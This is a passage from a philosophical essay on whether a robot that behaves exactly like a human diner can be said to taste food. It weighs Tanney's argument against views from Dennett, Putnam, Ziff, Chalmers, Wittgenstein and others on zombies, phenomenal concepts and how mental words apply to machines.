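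Dennett's example of the cauliflower pill is more useful to Tanney. Dennett loathes cauliflower, and someone offers him a pill that will make him like it while leaving its taste exactly as it was. He takes the pill and immediately becomes enthusiastic about cauliflower. The taste is in a way the same, since cauliflower has not begun to taste of chocolate cake, but his experience has changed so much that he resists saying that it tastes as it used to. If liking a food is part of how it tastes to someone, then Hugo's likes and dislikes are more than outward signs that a taste might or might not accompany. The doubter had thought of enjoyment as separate from the flavour and merely following it, but this is hard to maintain when she thinks about real meals.

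The doubter can still say that Hugo lacks whatever stayed the same when the pill took effect. Dennett would explain the sameness by saying that the person who took the pill still recognises cauliflower and can tell it from cake, which Hugo can do too. The doubter must therefore mean something by "flavour" that neither liking nor recognition accounts for. She can't draw that meaning from the example of the wine-tasting machine, because the machine lacks so much else.

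### People who receive only descriptions

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Lenhart Schubert describes "sensory mimics", people who come closer to Hugo than any machine of this kind. Bob has gone completely deaf, but his glasses display what people say to him, along with written descriptions of birdsong, traffic and music. He answers people normally and remarks that a motorbike is noisy or that the radio is playing one of his favourite songs. Alice is blind, and her glasses murmur descriptions of the scene into her ears. She greets a friend and admires her new haircut. Charlene was born unable to feel pain and wears a suit full of sensors that tells her through earbuds when, where and how badly she is being injured. She then groans or cries "Ow, my leg!"

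None of them need be lying. Bob's remarks about the motorbike are true, and he thinks of himself as hearing in a new way. But Schubert holds that Bob has no sensations of sound, and concludes that outward behaviour can't settle which sensations a creature has. Schubert then argues that engineers could build robots that work the same way.

His cases don't include a taste mimic, but it is easy to add one. Schubert thinks taste in the narrow sense has a fairly simple structure, with five dimensions: salty, sour, sweet, bitter and umami, the savoury taste of stock. Suppose an illness has destroyed Nina's senses of taste and smell. A sensor behind her teeth analyses what she eats, and she hears the result through an earpiece: "chicken stock, very salty". She tells the cook that the soup is too salty, and nobody at the table suspects that she can't taste it.

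Nina would have more trouble getting through a whole dinner. Much of what people call taste is really smell, which uses about 400 kinds of receptor, and words lose most of that detail. Dennett makes a similar point about birdsong. His bird book describes the osprey's cry as a series of short, sharp, cheeping whistles, which rules out many birds but still fits a wide range of sounds that he could tell apart if he heard them. "Thin and a little sour" fits a great many wines. If Nina's earpiece gives her that description for two wines, Ruth may be able to tell them apart when Nina can't. Nina's engineers could send longer descriptions, but she would still be listening to them after other people had started drinking. Paul spits out sour milk before he could describe the taste. A cold doesn't affect Nina's sensor, so when she has one she must remember to complain that everything is bland.

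Schubert accepts that his mimics have limits. Alice would need touch and her sense of her own body to walk around, and reaching for things would be harder still. If someone who knew Bob was deaf asked him whether he really perceived sounds, he would probably admit that he had no auditory sensations. What people say about their own senses is part of the ordinary evidence, so Bob matches a hearing person only in conversations that avoid the subject of his hearing. Charlene cries out to let people nearby know she has hurt herself, which gives her no reason to make a sound when she is alone. Paul, however, swears when he stubs his toe in an empty house.

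So these cases support a weaker conclusion than Schubert draws. A person can behave for a long time as though she had a sense she lacks, and she may fool observers who never see her alone or ask her the right question. Tanney can accept this, because if the guests learned about the earpiece and Nina told them she couldn't taste a thing, they would take back "she tasted the salt". They would do the same if they found out Paul had been wearing one.

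An opponent may imagine a better device, one that lets Nina pass every test, and add that she never confesses. If she still thinks to herself that she can't taste anything, she is pretending, and the guests should take their remark back for that reason. But suppose that she has had the device since birth, that it works instantly, and that it gives her as much detail as Ruth's nose gives Ruth. She never notices any words, and she would be baffled to hear that she couldn't taste. It is then no longer obvious that she is a mimic, and we might equally say she tastes by unusual means.

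Schubert has a reason for denying this. He thinks a sensation requires the brain to keep its descriptions of a thing closely tied to the detailed signals it derived them from, as when we look at a leaf and can go on examining any part of it. If the device still gives Nina only descriptions, however detailed, she doesn't meet this condition. But he arrived at the condition by thinking about Bob and Alice, who would say that something was missing. He needs a further argument to apply it to someone who would sincerely say that nothing was missing.

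### Super-blindsight

Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight. They say they can't see anything in part or all of their field of view, yet if someone persuades them to guess, they may say correctly whether the stripes on a screen are vertical or horizontal, or post a card through a tilted slot. In 1995 Ned Block imagined a patient with what he called super-blindsight, who learns to prompt himself to guess without being asked. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind field just comes to him, and he can talk about it, reason from it and act on it.

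Block used super-blindsight to separate two meanings of "consciousness". The patient's knowledge of the X is "access-conscious", meaning that he can use it freely in reasoning, speech and action, but it isn't phenomenally conscious. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, an abridged version of the 1995 paper, Block counts tasting, seeing, hearing, smelling and having pains as phenomenally conscious. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, objected that super-blindsight and Block's other cases do not show that one kind of consciousness can occur without the other. He says the two terms refer to the same thing on some readings, which he admits are contentious.

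Whichever of them is right, the patient would not pass for a sighted person even in conversation. In Block's story, he says that there is something it is like to see an X in his good field but nothing it is like to know about one in his blind field. Most people would conclude that he doesn't see the second X but somehow knows it is there, and Tanney could agree.

In a version for taste, a man swallows a spoonful of soup and the thought "too much salt" comes into his head, the way the date of a battle might. Asked what the soup tasted like, he says it tasted of nothing. He would probably never ask for a second helping out of pleasure. By ordinary standards, these facts count against saying that he tasted the soup, so he is not a counterexample to those standards.

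Schubert thinks blindsight prompts us to imagine more extreme cases, with more and more perception and still no experience. Real patients do make such cases easier to imagine. But the patients say they can't see, Bob would admit he doesn't hear, and Nina with her first earpiece can't tell the two wines apart, so in each case other people can find out what is missing. To get to a Hugo who tastes nothing, we have to imagine that nobody could ever find out, and none of these cases is an example of that. The doubter can fairly answer that if there were such an example, nobody would have noticed it.

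## Would a stricter rule spoil what these words explain?

Someone who thinks that Hugo tastes nothing might stop looking for a case that proves it and propose a stricter rule instead. Under such a rule, a creature "tastes*" something if it tastes it by the ordinary standards and also has insides like a human being's. When Paul and Hugo both complain about the soup, Paul tastes* the salt and Hugo does not. The fifth step of Tanney's argument is that a narrowed concept like this no longer explains what the old one explained.

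The rule is too vague to apply as it stands. Flies taste sugar with their feet and octopuses taste with their suckers, but neither is much like Paul inside. If the rule requires a human-like cortex, no fly has ever tasted* sugar. If it requires only nerve cells, flies qualify, but the person proposing it has to explain why having nerve cells matters so much more than how they are arranged. She might settle for nerve cells anyway, because Hugo has none.

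### Two guests who send back their soup

The cook asks why two bowls came back full. Under the ordinary rule, Ruth can tell him that Paul and Hugo both tasted too much salt. Under the new rule, she has to say that Paul tasted* too much salt and that Hugo registered too much salt in some other way. Her other explanations also split in two. To say that neither man could taste the second wine properly after the blue cheese, she now needs one sentence about Paul's tasting* and another about Hugo's registering.

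She also loses something when she explains why they agree. "They both sent the bottle back because they could both taste the cork" explains both verdicts. The new pair of sentences explains each verdict separately, which makes their agreement look like a coincidence. Ruth would soon want a word for whatever Paul and Hugo have in common, which a cold dulls and which lets them compare wines and change their minds, and that word would mean the same as "tastes".

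The added condition doesn't help Ruth predict anything at dinner either. Hearing that a stranger tastes* salt tells her no more about whether he will ask for water than hearing that he tastes it. The condition adds nothing even when only Paul's behaviour needs explaining. Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that pecks at anything red and is shown a scarlet tile. Saying "It pecked because the tile was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson one. Similarly, saying "Paul sent the soup back because he tasted* the salt" wrongly suggests that he would have eaten it if he had had the same palate but different insides, since Hugo, who differs from Paul in just that way, sent his back too.

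Even so, "spoil" overstates the loss. Anyone who tastes* salt also tastes it, so if Ruth says that Paul tastes* salt, she can still give every explanation of his conduct that used "tastes". The definition of "tastes*" contains "tastes", so she can't learn the new word without keeping the old one. She loses an explanation only if someone forbids her to apply "tastes" to Hugo.

The dinner example was also bound to favour Tanney. Hugo by definition behaves like Paul in every ordinary situation, so whether he meets some internal condition could make no visible difference at dinner. A fairer test is whether narrowing a concept has proved useful elsewhere, and why.

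### Whales and jade

People once called whales fish because they swim in the sea. In 1950, Rudolf Carnap used the example of fish to illustrate explication, his term for replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one. Zoologists found that animals that live in water share little else, while cold-blooded vertebrates with gills share a great deal, so they narrowed the concept to exclude whales. A child who learns that whales are mammals can infer that they have lungs and suckle their calves. The narrower concept was worth adopting even if whalers lost a convenient word for everything they chased in boats.

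Jade turned out differently. For centuries carvers treated it as one kind of stone, until in 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that they had been using two minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite. The two contain different elements and have different crystal structures, and jadeite is denser. Mineralogists needed to tell them apart, but they did so by using a new name for each, and jewellers still sell both as jade.

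Both discoveries were useful because a hidden likeness let people predict things that the visible likeness did not. The same could be true of "tastes*". A West African berry contains a protein that acts on the human tongue to make sour things taste sweet for half an hour or more. Suppose the berry is so unfamiliar that Hugo could be a duplicate for all ordinary purposes without reacting to it. Someone who knows that Paul tastes* lemons can predict that he will find them sweet after eating the berry, but she can't predict this about Hugo. A surgeon who wants to know whether cutting a nerve will ruin a patient's enjoyment of food also has reason to care about what is inside the patient, as doctors had good reason to care about the polio virus.

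An ordinary anaesthetic is less useful for telling them apart, because Hugo must go numb when Paul would. The narrowed word has an advantage only with new drugs, unusual injuries and instruments.

Even there, people would describe the difference with the old word. If the berry went round the table and Hugo pulled a face at the lemon while everyone else smiled, Ruth would say that it still tasted sour to him because he is built differently. People already vary in this way. Some cannot taste the bitterness of phenol-thio-urea, and nobody concludes that they have no sense of taste.

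It makes sense to narrow an old word when the old grouping supports few inferences. Zoologists stopped using "lives in water" as the mark of a fish, and so stopped counting whales as fish, because little else followed from it. The word "tasted" supports many more inferences. If Ruth hears that Paul tasted the wine, she can infer that he will notice if the waiter brings the wrong bottle, that he can say which of two sauces has more vinegar, and that he will lose interest in his food when he has a cold. This grouping already works well, so it is more like jade. Scientists who study human taste can have a special word for what goes on in Paul while the common word still applies to Hugo.

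Everyday explanations do mention the body, as when Ruth says Paul can't taste his dinner because he burnt his tongue. But she needs to know only that something is wrong with whatever he tastes with, not what his tongue sends to his brain.

### Ziff on robots and living creatures

So far the stricter rule has looked like a change to a word that already covers Hugo. In "The Feelings of Robots" (1959), Paul Ziff argued that our language already excludes robots. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, explains Ziff's claim as one about language, that only an expression for a living creature can go in front of "feels tired". For Ziff, a robot is a mechanism and is not alive, so "the robot feels tired" contradicts itself, however well the robot is engineered. Long (1994), in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*, quotes his remark that there could be a broken-down robot but not a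 dead one. Ziff also thought robots might calculate without literally reasoning, and voice apologies without actually apologizing.

If Ziff is right and Hugo is a mechanism, the common rule for "tastes" already excludes him. Tanney would then be the one proposing a change, and she would need to give the others a reason for it.

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reports a version of the argument that Ziff used in conversation. Suppose something that looks like a flower grows in your garden, but when you take it apart you find wheels, vacuum tubes and tiny furnaces. You would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. So we judge whether a thing is alive by its structure, and a thing that isn't alive can't be conscious.

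Putnam answers that plants do very little, so we have little except structure to go by. When something moves and talks like a human being, it is natural to give more weight to its behaviour and how that behaviour is organised. He also imagines two artificial people with the same psychology, one made of something soft like protoplasm and the other of hardware. Ziff's rule might make the soft one a conscious living thing and the hard one a mere machine. As a speaker of English, Putnam can't find any such requirement in the word "alive". He also replies that we can imagine a robot in love but not a married bachelor. This is less persuasive, because a good storyteller may be getting us to imagine that the robot is alive.

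Long defends Ziff against the charge of distortion by arguing that we should expect psychological words to become distorted when we apply them to a machine, because he thinks its apparent aims belong to its makers. When a fly struggles, we see it as trying to get free because we know what flies need and avoid. If we learned that a realistic beetle on the table ran on a watch battery, its movements would no longer suggest that it was trying to do anything.

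This objection works better against some words than others. When Paul asks for water after the soup, Ruth learns from "he's thirsty" that his body is short of water and that he will feel worse without it. If Hugo had no use for water, the word would mislead anyone looking after him. "He tasted the salt" depends much less on what a creature needs, since Paul can taste a wine that does him no good. Hugo would also tire and lose his temper if he went all day without a drink, because Paul would, so Ruth has reason to give him one. Long could still say that Hugo tires only because somebody built him to, but that objection to how he came by his needs would not show that Ruth's explanation fails at the table.

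Long also quotes Oswald Hanfling, a philosopher who disagrees with him. Hanfling says that we would need these words to deal with artificial people who behaved as we do, and that such people would resent it if we questioned whether they felt pain. Long replies that a machine might utter resentful words without expressing any resentment, but this doesn't answer Hanfling's point about need. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) makes a similar point about C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*. People who treated his remarks as mere noise would lose a great deal. If Hugo says that the oysters taste off, the guests would be wise to leave them. The guests could switch to the word "tastes*", but that wouldn't change whether his warning is a good one.

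### A decision about Oscar

Putnam rejects Ziff's argument, but he doesn't think the words already apply to robots. He imagines a robot, Oscar, who obeys the same psychological laws as humans. This makes Oscar a functional duplicate, so he resembles Paul more closely than Hugo has to. Putnam considers the arguments that Oscar must be conscious and the arguments that he can't be, and concludes that they all fail.

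Putnam considers someone who says that a sensation of red is a physical state. A human who sees red is in one physical state, P1, and Oscar is in another, P2, when he does whatever corresponds to seeing red. The sensation could be P1, which Oscar lacks, or the broader state of being in either P1 or P2, which he shares with us. Putnam complains that he can't tell from the theory which it is.

Putnam then imagines that the robots build robots, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations. He can picture being a conscious ROBOT and can also picture a ROBOT without sensations, so he concludes that there must be a fact he can never discover. Putnam thinks the philosopher has no reason to believe in this hidden fact. The philosopher already knows how ROBOTS are built and what psychological laws they obey, and his question seems deep only because he can form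 the sentence and imagine both answers. Putnam thinks we are in the same position when we ask whether robots have sensations.

Putnam concludes that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we do, we can find out whether a robot is awake or in pain the same way we find out about each other. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam compares it to "the present King of France is bald", which we understand even though, on his view, it has no truth value while France has no king. He would rather include robots, since discriminating between hard and soft bodies seems to him as silly as discriminating between skin colours. But he presents this as a preference, because his aim was to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them.

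Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam's paper, thought him too ready to give robots the vote, but did not doubt that people who met such a robot might helplessly accept it. That is roughly what happened to Hugo's fellow guests, who had in practice accepted him before they heard what was in his head. Someone could reply that they did so under a false impression, and that people may reconsider a decision when they learn they were mistaken about something important. The guests disagree about whether their mistake was important.

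The story of the ROBOTS will not convince everyone, because it has us look at the robot philosopher from outside, where his supposed extra fact seems unnecessary. A person who has just burnt her tongue may feel that she knows very well what she means when she asks whether Hugo's tongue hurts too. Putnam would point out that the robot philosopher says the same about ROBOTS. She will answer that she is relying on her pain, not on what she says about it.

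If Putnam is right about Oscar, the fourth step of Tanney's argument is too strong, because the existing rule doesn't cover duplicates. Either applying "tastes" to a duplicate or withholding it would extend the rule.

### Papineau on words that don't settle the case

David Papineau reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He is a physicalist who holds that being in pain or tasting chocolate just is being in some physical state, where "physical" also covers states we identify by their causes and effects. In *Theories of Consciousness*, he compares these particular states to being square or triangular, so being conscious at all is like having some shape or other. He thinks this general notion has too little content for us to tell which creatures other than ourselves it applies to.

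Researchers usually test a theory of consciousness against the states that people are aware of in themselves. Suppose they found that all of these states, and no others, involve oscillations of 35 to 75 cycles a second in the sensory cortex. They would still not know whether a creature without a cortex could be conscious. Scientists studying temperature had an advantage, because people already knew that heating raises it and that extremes of it make things boil or freeze. The scientists could therefore look for whatever has those causes and effects. Papineau thinks we have almost no such prior idea of what consciousness in general does.

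He suspects that we expect a sharp boundary because we think of self-awareness as a scanner that detects a special glow in some of our states. He compares this to the mistake of supposing that televised events have a luminous quality that cameras pick up. In fact, any event can appear on television if someone points a camera at it.

Papineau thinks that words for particular states have more content. We know, for instance, that bodily damage causes pain and that pain makes creatures avoid things. But he expects these words to be somewhat vague too. He guesses that cows definitely feel pain, that there may be no definite answer for lobsters, and that the answer will be even less clear for creatures from other planets or artificial creatures built in the future.

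Papineau's comparison with temperature gives Tanney some help. She is concerned with specific words such as "tastes", and people have a rich idea of what tasting does. Researchers who looked for whatever lets a creature tell sour wine from sweet, and tire of both after eight glasses, would find one such thing in Paul and another in Hugo. But Papineau thinks that we also pick out our experiences by having them and recalling them, and that a concept formed in this way could refer to something that only creatures built like us have. In every human who has tasted anything, the state that has these effects has occurred together with the nerve activity that makes it up, so nobody has had any reason to say which of them "tastes" refers to. Hugo has the state without that nerve activity, and there may be no fact about whether the word applies to him.

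Despite the indeterminacy, Ruth has a good practical reason to extend "tastes" to Hugo. She can then keep giving the cook one explanation for two full bowls, whereas if she withheld the word she would need two explanations and gain nothing until somebody passed round the berries. This reason holds even if she can no longer accuse those who withhold the word of misunderstanding it.

### Strawson on changing the subject

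In 1818 a New York court considered whether whale oil was fish oil. State law required an inspector to check fish oil, and a dealer who had bought whale oil refused to pay the inspector's fee. A well-known naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury found for the inspector. The legislature soon changed the law to exempt whale oil. If the law was meant to protect buyers from dirty or leaking barrels, it made no difference whether the animal had gills. The naturalist's concept was better for zoology, but it did not settle whether the dealer owed the fee.

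P. F. Strawson made a complaint of this kind about Carnap's method in 1963. He accepted that exact concepts are useful in science, but said that a scientific replacement doesn't help a philosopher who is puzzled by an everyday concept, because it changes the subject. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook, however excellent, to someone who has just sighed that he wished he understood the human heart.

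This suggests that a revised word is harmless when people use it for new questions, as mineralogists use "jadeite", but distorts when someone uses it to answer a question asked with the old word and leaves out what the asker wanted to know. Suppose the cook asks whether Hugo tasted the salt, to find out whether the second bowl was over-salted too. The answer "No, he has no nerve cells" would mislead him. If a neurologist asked the same question to choose volunteers for a brain scan, she would get the information she needs from the same answer.

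The stricter rule doesn't help the doubter much either. She wanted to know whether the soup has a flavour for Hugo. If she makes nerve cells part of what "tastes*" means, then "Hugo doesn't taste* it" is true by definition, and she is no closer to an answer. His lack of nerve cells might be evidence that the soup has no flavour for him, but she would need an argument for that, not a definition. Only someone who thinks that experiencing a flavour is simply a kind of nerve activity could say that the new word captures the doubter's question.

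Strawson's complaint doesn't protect everyday concepts from all correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* describes his view that we cannot do without certain core concepts, such as those of a person and a body, and that these concepts can be legitimate without being reduced to the concepts of science. That may be true of "person", but scientists could still show that people have misapplied "tastes" to some creature, as long as they showed it by the standards of the question people were asking.

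### When the public changes the rule

People other than philosophers and scientists can also revise these words. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, imagines that we meet aliens on a distant planet, trade with them, befriend them and sometimes fall in love with them. Years later, scientists find that the aliens' brains are so different from ours that, according to our best theories, the aliens have no conscious experience. We could accept this or decide that something must be wrong with the theories. Shevlin thinks that chatbots and artificial companions are creating a milder version of this problem, since a growing number of users sincerely say that these systems have feelings.

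One objection is that popular opinion should not influence a scientific theory. If most people stopped believing that human activity warms the climate, climatologists would have no reason to change their minds. Shevlin replies that climate believers and sceptics can agree, in principle, on what measurements would settle their dispute. Consciousness researchers do not even agree on what they are trying to explain. Many of their arguments about machines also rest on intuition. Ned Block's stories of people doing the work of neurons, for example, depend on readers finding it absurd that such an arrangement could have experiences. People who grow up with artificial friends may not share this intuition, and some of them will become consciousness researchers.

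Shevlin does not firmly endorse the view that consciousness is partly a matter of how we interpret one another. He prefers a moderate version, in which public attitudes have some bearing on whether a machine is conscious but do not settle the question, and in which discoveries about how the machine works can still count for or against its being conscious.

Tanney has a reason to be wary of this support, since a usage can spread without explaining anything, as talk of witches did. Suppose people began to say that a chatbot had tasted a wine because it wrote so well about one. If Ruth then heard that somebody had tasted the wine, she could no longer infer that he would notice if the waiter brought the wrong bottle. Loosening the word this way would do more damage than narrowing it to "tastes*", which at least preserves every inference Ruth used to make about Paul.

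Shevlin's main worry about the bolder versions of the view concerns suffering. When a cook drops a lobster into boiling water, it is hard to believe that whether the animal suffers depends on how easily we can fit it into our everyday vocabulary. The same goes for Hugo when he burns his tongue. The guests can choose a word for his state and ask which word explains more of what he does next, but anyone who wonders whether the burn hurts him will think there was an answer before the guests chose.

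## Is there a concept of felt experience that the argument leaves untouched?

When Hugo burns his tongue, the doubter can agree with the other guests that he saw the steam, is wide awake, and tasted the soup before he pushed it away. She questions only whether the burn feels like anything to him. This is the main objection to Tanney, which Robb raises on behalf of people who take zombies seriously. They can accept that a behavioural duplicate sees and is awake, and claim only that he may lack phenomenal consciousness, which each of us grasps from our own case. Tanney's warning about zombies who cannot see therefore doesn't apply to their claim.

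This concession is easier to make for some words than for others. "He saw the steam, but there was nothing it was like for him to see it" is strange but intelligible, and survey participants were willing to say that a simple robot saw red. "His tongue hurts, but he feels nothing" sounds like a contradiction. *Functionalism and Qualia* (Shoemaker 1975) quotes Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who thought it "totally unacceptable" that an organism might be in pain while feeling nothing at all. So the doubter can't grant that Hugo's tongue hurts as readily as she grants that he saw the steam. If she refuses to say it hurts, she is withholding an everyday word, and Tanney will ask for her reason. If she says it hurts in one sense but not in another, she needs two concepts for one English word.

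### Two concepts and one word

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, the free use of information that he allowed his super-blindsight patient. He thinks that using "conscious" for both has caused the same kind of trouble as the single word that seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence used for heat and temperature. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B, but when they measured how much ice each source melted in a given time, B came out hotter. Block admits that he can't define phenomenal consciousness without going in a circle and can only point to it with examples and rough synonyms such as "experience".

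Block gives an everyday example. You are deep in conversation when you realise, at noon, that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. Block says that you had phenomenal consciousness of the noise all along, but access consciousness of it only from noon. If he is right, people already have a use for both concepts. But someone could also describe the case in everyday words, by saying that you heard the drill and didn't attend to it. You may also have been raising your voice over the noise before noon, so the example doesn't show that experience can make no difference to behaviour.

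Access consciousness doesn't quite match the everyday words that Tanney defends, either. Block's definition requires a representation inside the creature that is "poised" for use, and Stoljar explains being poised as a disposition in *In Praise of Poise*. Hugo has all the right dispositions to speak and act, but nobody at the table knows whether he has such representations. The doubter should therefore be careful about saying that Hugo has access consciousness but lacks phenomenal consciousness.

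Chalmers draws a similar distinction in *The Conscious Mind*. A psychological concept picks out a mental state by the part it plays in producing behaviour, and a phenomenal concept picks it out by how it feels. "Pain" can mean the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature pull away, or a certain unpleasant feeling. In people the two nearly always occur together, so Ruth doesn't have to say which she means when she tells the cook that Paul is in pain. On this account, Tanney has described the psychological concept correctly but left out the phenomenal one.

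Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, describes several competing theories of how phenomenal concepts work. Brian Loar compared these concepts to the ability to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. Others compare them to "now", which picks out a time without describing it. Papineau suggests that a thought about an experience contains an example of the experience, much as quotation marks contain a word. On any of these theories, Paul can think "that feeling again" about his burnt tongue without thinking about what the feeling makes him do. This fits how people talk about themselves. They don't defend "my tongue hurts" by pointing out that they have just asked for water, so the first step of Tanney's argument is most convincing when people are talking about someone else.

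But the same theories do little to help Paul apply the concept to anyone else. He can recognise only his own feeling as "one of those", not Hugo's or Ruth's. To apply the concept to Ruth, he has to go by either her behaviour or what is inside her, and the concept doesn't determine which he should use.

### The cost of a concept that explains nothing

Chalmers imagines a zombie twin in a universe without conscious experience. The twin tells zombie materialists that their theory can't do justice to conscious experience, and he is wrong because his universe contains none. Yet his words have the same physical causes as Chalmers's own, so a complete physical explanation of why Chalmers wrote his book need not mention experience either. Chalmers accepts this consequence. *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies* (McDermott 2013) quotes him calling consciousness "explanatorily irrelevant"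 to our claims and judgements about it. He leaves open whether experience has any effects, but he thinks that we can explain everything people do without it.

Tanney's argument then has no bearing on the phenomenal concept. She thinks a word's use in explaining conduct determines which creatures it applies to. If a concept explains no conduct, its application must depend on something else, and withholding it from Hugo can't undermine an explanatory role it doesn't have. This narrows her conclusion, but she can still be right about "sees", "tastes" and "is awake" as people use them in everyday conversation.

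This reply also creates a problem for the doubter's own explanations of behaviour. When Paul stubs his toe in an empty house and swears, she will want to say that he swore because it hurt. If "hurt" expresses the phenomenal concept, then on Chalmers's view the injury and the activity in Paul's nerves already explain the swearing, and the feeling adds nothing. If it expresses the psychological concept, her explanation is good, but it may work just as well when Hugo swears. Even her question about Hugo's tongue can be fully explained without mentioning any feeling. Ross (2013) argues in *Inconceivable Minds* that this irrelevance makes the best-known zombie argument against physicalism untenable.

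Chalmers replies that we have direct access to our experiences, so we don't learn about them through their effects. That may explain how Paul knows that his tongue hurts, but it doesn't restore the everyday explanation of why he swore. Many people would rather give up a philosopher's concept than that explanation.

The doubter can avoid this problem by saying that the feeling is a physical state. People who take this view, whom Chalmers calls type-B materialists, hold that "pain" and some description of nerve activity express different concepts of one thing, as "heat" and "molecular motion" do. Zombies are then conceivable but impossible, and Paul did swear because it hurt. Defenders of the view say that something special about phenomenal concepts makes feelings seem different from brain states. Chalmers thinks the view fails, arguing that no feature of these concepts can both be explained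 physically and account for what we know about our own experience.

Even if the materialists can answer him, their view has an awkward consequence for the doubter. McDermott quotes a passage in which Papineau imagines functional duplicates of us with silicon parts. The concepts these duplicates apply to their own inner states would refer to silicon states, which Papineau calls "schmonscious", and silicon philosophers could truly say that humans lack them. If Hugo turned out to be such a duplicate, he and the doubter would each lack something the other had, and she would need to explain why only his lack mattered.

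### The diary and the beetle

Wittgenstein doubted that anyone could have a concept of a sensation that had no connection with public signs. In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation and writing "S" on each day that he has it. He can't define the sign for other people, so he tries to define it for himself by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. When he later writes "S" again, he does so because the sensation seems the same, and he has no way to distinguish its seeming the same from its being the same. Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

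Wittgenstein is more convincing if we take him to mean that a sign has a meaning only where there is a difference between using it correctly and using it incorrectly, and that the diarist has done nothing to create one. If his point were only that the diarist can't check his memory, he would be relying on something like verificationism, and an obvious reply would be that people often trust memories they can't check. In section 270 he gives the sign a use: the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S", so he can report the rise without an instrument. Wittgenstein remarks that it then seems not to matter whether the diarist has recognised the sensation correctly, so the supposed inner object contributes nothing to the sign's public use.

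Paul's word for his burnt tongue, "hurts", differs from "S" because he learned it from adults who saw him fall over and has always used it in a public setting. A defender of phenomenal concepts can say that Paul used the public word to direct his attention to the feeling, and that once he had noticed the feeling he could think about it apart from its usual causes and effects. On this account, the concept has a respectable origin and there is a right and a wrong way to use it in ordinary cases, so section 258 doesn't rule it out. It is a further question whether the concept keeps its sense when Paul applies it to a creature that meets every public standard but has no feeling, and section 293 concerns a similar question.

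Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". No one can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only from his own. The boxes might hold different things, things that keep changing, or nothing. Wittgenstein says that if the word "beetle" has a use among these people, it isn't as the name of the thing in the box, which "cancels out" of the common language. He doesn't deny that people have pains, but he thinks that if we treat "pain" as the name of a private object, we make the object irrelevant to the word.

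Shoemaker reports how Alan Donagan applied this to toothache. On Donagan's reading, you and I have the same sensation if each of us has something frightful that we would naturally express by holding our jaw, and its inner character makes no difference to what "toothache" means. This allows our boxes to hold different beetles, but it still requires each of us to have something frightful, and the doubter suspects that Hugo's box is empty. Tanney can reply that we go by behaviour like Hugo's when we say that a person has something frightful: he holds his jaw, refuses pudding and asks for the dentist's number. The doubter will answer that we go by such behaviour because we take it to express a feeling.

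### Could zombies have started talking about experience?

Moody (1994), in *Conversations with Zombies*, offers the doubter a way to hold that felt experience explains something. He accepts that a zombie who grew up among us could pick up our talk about experience, but he thinks a world of zombies could never have invented it. They might wake with apparent memories that didn't fit their other beliefs and call this dreaming, but they would not wonder, as human philosophers have, whether dreams are experiences during sleep or only false memories on waking. Nor would they understand the shots in the *Terminator* films that show the robot's view of the street with distances and speeds along the bottom of the screen. Moody thinks human audiences follow these shots because they can conceive of looking at such readouts inwardly. He concludes that we could tell zombies from humans by their culture,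 but not by how any individual behaves.

If Moody is right, people's experiences help to explain why they have certain puzzles and films. Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, objects that Moody has forgotten his own definition of a zombie. If every zombie behaves as some human being would, a planet of zombies will come up with whatever a planet of human beings would. Flanagan and Polger, who also replied to Moody, said that zombies might develop words for mental states but were very unlikely to. Dennett answers that zombies must be exactly as likely to do so as we are. If Paul once asked his mother whether green looked the same to her, a behavioural duplicate of him would have asked too.

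Moody could withdraw the definition and say that creatures without experience would not behave like us, or at least would not keep doing so for generations on their own. He would then have to deny that a community of perfect duplicates could lack experience. Tanney would welcome that conclusion, but to reach it through his argument she would have to accept his claim about what led people to talk about experience, which is a guess about the causes of human culture.

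Dennett thinks that nearly everyone who claims to imagine a zombie makes a mistake like Moody's by imagining something too simple, such as a creature that pulls its hand off a hot stove but never dreads the stove afterwards. He calls a zombie that can also reflect on its own states a "zimbo". He argues that any zombie that behaves just like a person must be a zimbo, since a questioner can always ask what it was like to answer the last question. A burned zimbo remembers the burn, complains about it, resolves to be more careful and perhaps wants revenge on the cook. Dennett appeals only to such effects to explain why pain hurts so much in people and doesn't in insects. He challenges believers in zombies to find a difference between a zimbo and a conscious person that is not just the difference between a zimbo and a simpler zombie.

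This is a useful test for anyone thinking about Hugo. If the doubter pictures him saying "ow" and going calmly back to his soup, she hasn't pictured Hugo, who will mention his tongue twice more during the meal and blow on his coffee. When she corrects the picture, she may lose some of her confidence. If she doesn't, Dennett suspects that she thinks of consciousness as a separate part that could be removed while everything else kept working. He compares this with asking what health is for, given that something unhealthy could in principle climb Everest or swim the Channel. That question makes sense only if health is an extra component, which it isn't.

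The comparison with health identifies a mistake the doubter may be making, but doesn't show that she is making it. We easily see that a body whose every part works properly is healthy, because that is what we mean by "healthy". The doubter doesn't find it equally obvious that a creature that dreads stoves and complains of burns must feel something. Dennett replies that no one has given him a good reason to believe in the difference. She thinks her own sore tongue is a good reason, and he answers that a zimbo would say that too.

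### Words with asterisks

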